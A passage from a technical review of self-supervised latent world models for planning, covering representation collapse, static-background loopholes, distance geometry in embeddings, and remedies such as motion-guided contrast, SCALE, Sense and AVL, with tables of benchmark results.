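| SIGReg and VISReg, batch of 128 | nothing by design | SIGReg ahead by 1.7 to 2.5 points |
| SIGReg and VISReg, batches of 128 and 512 | batch size | VISReg ahead by 0.2 to 2.9 points |
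| LeWorldModel and PLDM, 13 changes | training settings | equal on average |
| LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, new blocks | encoder, pretraining, size of the embedding, inputs in Yin and colleagues' test | depends on the test |
| DINO-WM and DreamerV3, new walls and blocks | encoder, pretraining, predictor | DINO-WM ahead by 6 and 16 points |
| PLDM and reinforcement learning, new mazes | planning instead of a learned policy | PLDM far ahead |

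Both of the cleaner comparisons show little difference, but they cover a narrow range of methods, since SIGReg, VISReg and most of PLDM's terms all control the statistics of the embeddings. Unlike Hlynsson and colleagues' experiment, none of these tests compares such a term with a contrastive loss or a decoder in an otherwise identical world model, so they neither confirm nor contradict how the remedies ranked on the held-out car.

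Other design choices can matter more than how a model avoids collapse. DINO-WM and JEPA-WM both avoid it by freezing DINOv2, yet their scores in Yin and colleagues' test differed by 32 points on training shapes and 10 points on new ones.

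## Can an embedding avoid collapse and still be useless for planning?

In the toy-car task, the start and goal pictures always show the same car. An encoder that records only which car is in the picture gives both the same embedding, so every plan scores zero, as it would after a complete collapse. Yet this embedding varies across the data set and is perfectly predictable. Sphering does not rule it out, and neither do several later anti-collapse terms.

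### Eight features that identify nine toys

Suppose nine toys appear equally often in training. A feature that depends only on the toy is a list of nine numbers. Requiring a mean of zero removes one degree of freedom, which leaves room for eight independent features. One possible set begins like this:

- The first feature is 2.12 for toy 1, −2.12 for toy 2 and 0 for the rest.
- The second is 1.22 for toys 1 and 2, −2.45 for toy 3 and 0 for the rest.

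The pattern continues up to the eighth feature, which is 0.35 for toys 1 to 8 and −2.83 for toy 9. Each feature has mean zero and variance 1, and no two are correlated, so they satisfy the sphering constraint exactly. No action changes the toy, so a predictor that returns its input has zero error. The embedding places any two toys 4.24 apart but maps all 162 views of one toy to the same point. The effective rank is 8, the maximum, so checking it would not reveal the problem either.

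According to Schüler and colleagues, unit variance makes a feature non-trivial and decorrelation makes it informative. The eight features meet both conditions but contain no information about the viewpoint.

Lighting makes the loophole larger in the main experiment of Hlynsson and colleagues, because no action changes it. Nine cars under six lighting conditions give 54 combinations, which allow 53 features of this kind, enough to fill all but 11 coordinates of a 64-dimensional embedding.

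The sphering constraint permits an embedding that encodes only the object's identity, but training may not find it. LARP's 8-dimensional sphered encoder did not, since it reached 85.1% on a training car. In NORB, the current view and the action determine the next view exactly, so viewpoint features can also reach zero error, and the loss is then the same for both kinds of feature. Identity features gain an advantage when the predictor makes errors on everything that moves, because they stay the same between views and the predictor only has to copy them.

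A Gaussian target rules out this embedding, since nine points are far from a Gaussian distribution. It is less effective when every episode has its own background, because with thousands of backgrounds an encoder can spread them out to match the target.

### The early finding about slow features

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) describes the loophole for VICReg and for SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses the InfoNCE loss. If each sequence of images has its own pattern of Gaussian noise that stays fixed from frame to frame, the encoder can copy some of the noise values into the embedding, and the predictor can return its input. The prediction error is then zero, and the embedding's variance is high enough to avoid VICReg's variance penalty. The covariance penalty is also zero because the noise values are independent.

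They tested this with 28-by-28-pixel images in which each action moves a blurred dot. They put either random pixel noise or a photograph behind the dot. The background changed at every frame in one version and stayed the same for all 17 frames of a sequence in the other. After training the model on a million sequences, they froze it and fitted a linear readout to recover the dot's position from the predicted embeddings.

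All methods worked when the background changed at every frame. When the background was fixed, VICReg and SimCLR failed to capture the dot, even with settings tuned separately for each type and strength of noise. Reconstruction worked until the brightest background pixels were about one and a half times as bright as the dot, and inverse dynamics worked throughout.

A second test used three dots in separate colour channels. The actions moved one dot, another moved at random, and the third stayed still within each sequence but changed position between sequences. The table gives the readout's typical error as a fraction of the picture's width.

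| Method | Dot moved by the actions | Randomly moving dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

VICReg located the controlled dot less accurately than an untrained network. Inverse dynamics had the opposite fault and lost the stationary dot, which would matter if that dot were an obstacle or a target. Reconstruction kept both, but the test favors it because the three dots are equally large and the images contain nothing else to reconstruct.

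The experiments did not include planning, and the images were very simple. Sobal, Jyothir and colleagues suggested fixing the problem by feeding the model differences between images, adding a hierarchy of models, or penalising embeddings that stay constant over time. PLDM later used a penalty of this last kind. *MotionJEPA* (2026) also encodes the difference between two frames and adds a term that rewards the model for including whatever changed.

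### Static collapse in LeWorldModel

In *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models*, Chen, Hou and colleagues tested a current model for the same fault. In the Cube task, where a robot arm moves a cube, they replaced everything more than a metre from the camera with a photograph, chosen at random for each episode and kept throughout it. The arm, the cube and the effects of the actions stayed the same.

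On Cube, LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 74% with the original background to 52% with random ones. That may be little better than chance, since random actions reached 48% on Cube in Boylan and Hokamp's trials. In a two-dimensional plot, the embeddings formed one tight cluster per episode. A small network fitted to the frozen embeddings located the cube with an average error of 1.3 cm with the original background and 10.5 cm with the random ones, and a cube must be within 4 cm of its goal to count as a success.

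Recording the background hurts planning because the encoder drops or shrinks other information to make room for it. The background itself is the same in the start and goal pictures, so it would add nothing to the distance between them if the predictor were exact.

### Why negatives from the same episode help

The remedy adds a contrastive loss to LeWorldModel's prediction loss and SIGReg. For each transition, Chen and colleagues take the true next picture and six others from the same episode. They compute the cosine of the angle between the predicted change in the embedding, ẑ − z, and the change to each candidate j, zⱼ − z, then convert the seven cosines into probabilities pⱼ.

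If the embedding records only the background, all seven candidates are identical. The encoder can then do no better than assign each a probability of 1/7, which gives a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95, when only one candidate counts as correct. According to Gulati and Nemenman, such negatives make the loss a bound on the information that the prediction and the next embedding share once the trajectory is known. Recording anything that stays fixed within the trajectory therefore cannot lower the loss.

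The six alternatives are not all equally wrong, however, because some may show almost the same state as the true next picture. Chen and colleagues grade them by optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each part of the picture has moved. A pretrained network computes the flow from the current picture to each candidate. If dⱼ is the average difference in pixels between that flow and the flow to the true next picture, with moving regions counting most, then the target probabilities and the loss are

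qⱼ = exp(−dⱼ/20) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ/20)

L = −Σⱼ qⱼ ln pⱼ

For three candidates 0, 10 and 60 pixels away, the targets are 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03, so the loss hardly separates the first two but pushes the third well away.

The table compares the result with results from four other models. LIBERO-Object is a set of ten robot-arm tasks in scenes with several objects, most of which stay still.

| Model | Cube | Cube, random backgrounds | LIBERO-Object |
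|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 74% | 52% | 14% |
| LeWorldModel with motion-guided contrast | 76% | 78% | 54% |
| Sensorimotor World Models (action regression) | 84% | 78% | 40% |
| PLDM | 65% | 62% | 38% |
| DINO-WM | 78% | 68% | 68% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials, so a difference between two of them has a standard error of about 9 points. The drop to 52% and the recovery to 78% both exceed two standard errors, and the gain on LIBERO-Object exceeds four.

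With random backgrounds, action regression did as well as the new loss without using optical flow. PLDM, which also predicts actions, lost only 3 points. This suggests that there are several ways to prevent static collapse by tying the embedding to what changes.

The negatives explain only part of the result. With the same candidates but a single correct answer, as in InfoNCE, success was 56% on Cube with random backgrounds and 34% on LIBERO-Object. On Cube, removing the background as a shortcut therefore added 4 points, which could be chance, and the graded targets added another 22. Removing SIGReg from the full method cut success to 58% on Cube and 14% on LIBERO-Object, so the new loss complements SIGReg but cannot replace it here.

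Optical flow also assumes that the background stands still, which a moving camera would violate. Success also depends on the method's temperature setting, which is 20 in the formula above. Across six values, success on LIBERO-Object ranged from 34% to 54%, and the table shows the highest figure.

### Information that is present but hardly affects distance

An embedding can also contain the whole state and still mislead a planner, because the planner uses only distances between embeddings. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, show that a coordinate with variance λ contributes 2λ on average to the squared distance between two random embeddings. A low-variance coordinate therefore has little effect on the planner's distance, even though a linear readout can scale it up.

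Equal variances do not solve this. Suppose an embedding has n independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1, of which k hold the state exactly and the rest are unrelated to it. With equal spreads, the paper's calculation gives a correlation of √(k/n) between squared distances in the embedding and squared distances between states. For a position described by two numbers in a 192-coordinate embedding, the correlation is 0.10, although a readout would recover the position perfectly and SIGReg would have nothing to correct. If the two position coordinates have a tenth of the spread of the others, the correlation falls to 0.001.

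The paper's method, SCALE, adds a term to LeWorldModel's loss that raises this correlation directly. At each training step it draws 4,096 pairs of pictures, half from within short sequences and half from different episodes. It then computes

L_corr = 1 − correlation(‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖², ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖²)

where q is the true state, such as the position and angle of a block. The simulator supplies q during training, and the planner never sees it.

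A control model received the same states but had to predict them from the embedding with an extra network. This makes the state easy to read from the embedding without requiring the state to affect distances. In the table, alignment is the rank correlation between distances in the embedding and distances between states. Success is averaged over search budgets from 30 to 9,000 candidate sequences per plan, so it is lower than in most other tests. In PointMaze, a ball moves through a maze.

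| Task | Alignment: LeWorldModel | Alignment: control | Alignment: SCALE | Success: LeWorldModel | Success: control | Success: SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 63.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 78.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 64.3% | 68.4% | 70.8% |
| TwoRoom | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 82.5% | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 80.9% | 78.7% | 83.4% |

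TwoRoom is the clearest case. A linear readout of LeWorldModel's embedding already explained more than 99% of the variance in position, and predicting position during training barely helped, while correcting the distances added 10 points. This supports the earlier suggestion that the problem was the distance, not the information in the embedding.

On PushT, the control did slightly better than SCALE even though its alignment hardly improved. DINO-WM had an alignment of 0.70 there but succeeded in only 51.7% of trials, less often than LeWorldModel. Good alignment with the state is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good planning.

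Distance between states may also be the wrong target. In a maze, two points on either side of a wall are close in position but many actions apart. In single training runs on PointMaze, success was 80.2% without the term, 91.7% at a weight of 0.03, 83.4% at the standard weight of 0.1, and 75.2% at 1.0. Forcing the embedding to follow straight-line distance too closely may have lowered success. The method also needs the true state for every training image, which recordings of real scenes rarely include.

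### Distances that depend on direction

Sense, which a different Hu proposes in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, learns distances from the order of events and needs no such labels. It measures the distance from x to y as

d(x→y) = Σᵢ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ)

so only coordinates that increase count. Put an upright cup at (3, 1) and a tipped one at (0, 2). The distance from upright to tipped is 1, and the distance back is 3. The two directions differ by exactly the difference between the sums of the coordinates, here 4 and 2, so an encoder can mark an event as hard to undo by lowering that sum.

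Training takes a state and a later state from the same trajectory, and the encoder has to make the later one closer than the other candidates in the batch:

L = −(1/B) Σ_b ln [exp(−d(z_b→y_b)) / Σₖ exp(−d(z_b→yₖ))]

As with InfoNCE, a constant encoder has a loss of ln B. Hu proves that a constant encoder is not a local minimum if some encoder can place later states closer than average, because a slight move towards that encoder lowers the loss. The encoder trains on this loss alone, and the predictor learns afterwards from fixed embeddings.

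If a cup tips over and never rises again in the data, the tipped state often appears as the future of an upright one, but an upright state never appears as the future of a tipped one. Training therefore shortens the distance from upright to tipped and lengthens the distance from tipped to upright. Hu tested this in four small worlds, each with 32-by-32-pixel images and 50,000 random moves. A cup could tip over, an agent could fall off a cliff, a box in Sokoban could get stuck against a wall, and a pole could fall.

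The return distance separated irreversible steps from ordinary ones almost perfectly, with a probability of 0.95 to 1.00 that an irreversible step scored higher, where 0.5 is chance. For LeWorldModel the probability was 0.39 to 0.59, but the comparison is uneven because LeWorldModel has no return distance and Hu had to use the length of the step instead.

When planning toward goals three steps away, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% to 100% of trials. The table gives failure rates at the longest distances, which were 15 steps for the pendulum and up to 40 for the other tasks. The middle column covers LeWorldModel, VICReg and a target network.

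| World | Failure rate, three other methods | Failure rate, Sense |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 38–52% | 0% |
| Cliff | 41–76% | 1% |
| Sokoban | 29–68% | 4% |
| Pendulum | 49–65% | 33% |

Hu then replaced the learned predictor with the true physics. LeWorldModel still failed in 42% of trials on Cliff and 54% on Cup, so its failures there came from the distances, not from wrong predictions. On TwoRoom, where everything is reversible, Sense reached every goal and LeWorldModel reached 91%.

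Direction explains only part of this benefit. The planner adds the distance to the goal and the distance back, and that sum is the same both ways. When Hu retrained the encoder with a symmetric distance, 7% of the longest Cliff trials and 1% of the Sokoban trials ended in an irreversible event, against none with Sense. The difference was large only on Cup, at 33%. In the other worlds, much of the benefit may therefore come from learning which states follow which.

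Sense also has the identity loophole. Its candidates come mostly from other trajectories, so a background fixed within each episode would identify the right answer. None of the five environments has such backgrounds, and all the experiments are small. The distances also depend on who made the recordings. If an expert never moves a block away from its target, placing the block there would look impossible to reverse.

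### Losing the effect of an action

*AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that SIGReg and VICReg act on the distribution of embeddings without regard to the action that led to each one. If the images are varied enough, that distribution can show no sign of collapse even when the model predicts almost the same change for two actions with different physical results. No penalty on the distribution alone can detect this.

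Their method, AVL, trains in two stages and keeps SIGReg throughout. In the first stage an extra network φ helps to recover five successive actions from the current embedding z and its change Δz, using the difference

r = φ(z, Δz) − φ(z, 0)

If the embedding has not changed, r is zero, so the network cannot guess the action from the current picture alone. The second stage lasts two more epochs, during which the current picture is sometimes noisy while the target stays clean. Qiao and colleagues freeze the action network in this stage but keep its loss, because without that loss the encoder could make noisy and clean pictures agree by discarding information about the actions.

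To test the first stage, they ran 12 action sequences from each of 100 states in TwoRoom and compared the distances between the predicted changes with the distances between the real outcomes. The rank correlation was 0.35 for LeWorldModel, 0.51 after the first stage and 0.53 after the second.

Each cell below gives planning success with clean pictures, then with strong noise whose standard deviation is a tenth of the brightness range.

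| Model | TwoRoom | PushT | Reacher | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 88.4% / 65.7% | 96.0% / 15.3% | 86.4% / 42.6% | 73.2% / 52.6% |
| Action stage only | 92.8% / 76.0% | 95.5% / 10.0% | 82.4% / 82.6% | 69.1% / 64.2% |
| Noise training only | 85.2% / 82.6% | 91.6% / 31.3% | 84.0% / 84.0% | 72.4% / 68.0% |
| AVL | 93.2% / 88.7% | 96.0% / 81.5% | 85.2% / 78.2% | 78.2% / 72.7% |

LeWorldModel was not trained on noisy images, so the fair comparison for AVL is with noise training alone. On PushT, AVL beats noise training alone by 50 points, and neither stage comes close to that lead by itself. On Reacher, noise training alone did better than the full method.

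These results support AVL as a way to make planning robust, but they are weaker evidence that LeWorldModel had lost the effects of actions. LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of clean PushT trials, which would be very unlikely without that information. Its embedding probably did contain the information, but noise in the image moved the embedding further than the actions did. The experiments were also run only in simulation.

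### The case for general-purpose terms

VICReg and SIGReg are meant to prevent collapse without information about the task, so an identity feature is not a defect for that purpose. An agent that has to sort nine toys needs the eight features that are useless for turning them. Balestriero and LeCun designed their Gaussian target for cases where the later task is unknown, and they don't claim that distances will measure the number of actions.

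Each of the more specific terms requires some knowledge of the task or the data. Motion-guided contrast assumes that movement matters and that the background stays still. SCALE requires someone to choose which state variables matter, and AVL requires recorded actions. A wrong choice can lose useful information, as in the three-dot experiment, where inverse dynamics discarded a dot that an agent might have needed.

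General-purpose terms also do well on standard benchmarks, where LeWorldModel reaches 96% on PushT and 86% on Reacher. With motion-guided contrast, success rates on PushT, TwoRoom, Reacher and the original Cube stayed within 2 points of LeWorldModel's. But these tasks mostly show the same scene in every episode. A background that never changes has no variance, so an encoder cannot use it to satisfy SIGReg. Good results on these tasks therefore provide no evidence about recordings from many different rooms.

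Changing the training data could also solve this problem. Sobal, Jyothir and colleagues found that backgrounds did no harm when they changed at every frame, so replacing the background partway through training sequences might work without adding a new loss or changing the general-purpose term. However, someone would have to decide in advance what counts as background.

### Evidence that could decide between the two views

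A direct test would vary only the number of backgrounds, from one for the whole data set to one per episode. If general-purpose terms are sufficient, some choice of SIGReg's weight and the embedding's size should keep planning success steady. Chen and colleagues used the same settings for LeWorldModel with both kinds of background, so better tuning might recover part of the 22 points. The 2022 experiments suggest that it would not recover all of them, because VICReg still failed there after tuning.

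The test should also include tasks that depend on something fixed within an episode, such as the position of a wall or which of several objects the agent should fetch. If terms that reward change improve planning with random backgrounds but fail on these tasks, they have replaced one omission with another. A method that succeeds on both kinds of task would be good evidence that general-purpose terms leave out something every planner needs.

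Replacing the predictor with the true physics, as Hu did, can help tell whether planning fails because of bad distances or bad predictions, and reading the state out of the embedding can help tell bad distances from missing information. The trials should exclude goals that random actions often reach, because such goals made AC-MTM's lead on Scene hard to interpret. Recordings of real robots in many different rooms would then show how often the loophole matters outside a test designed to create it.
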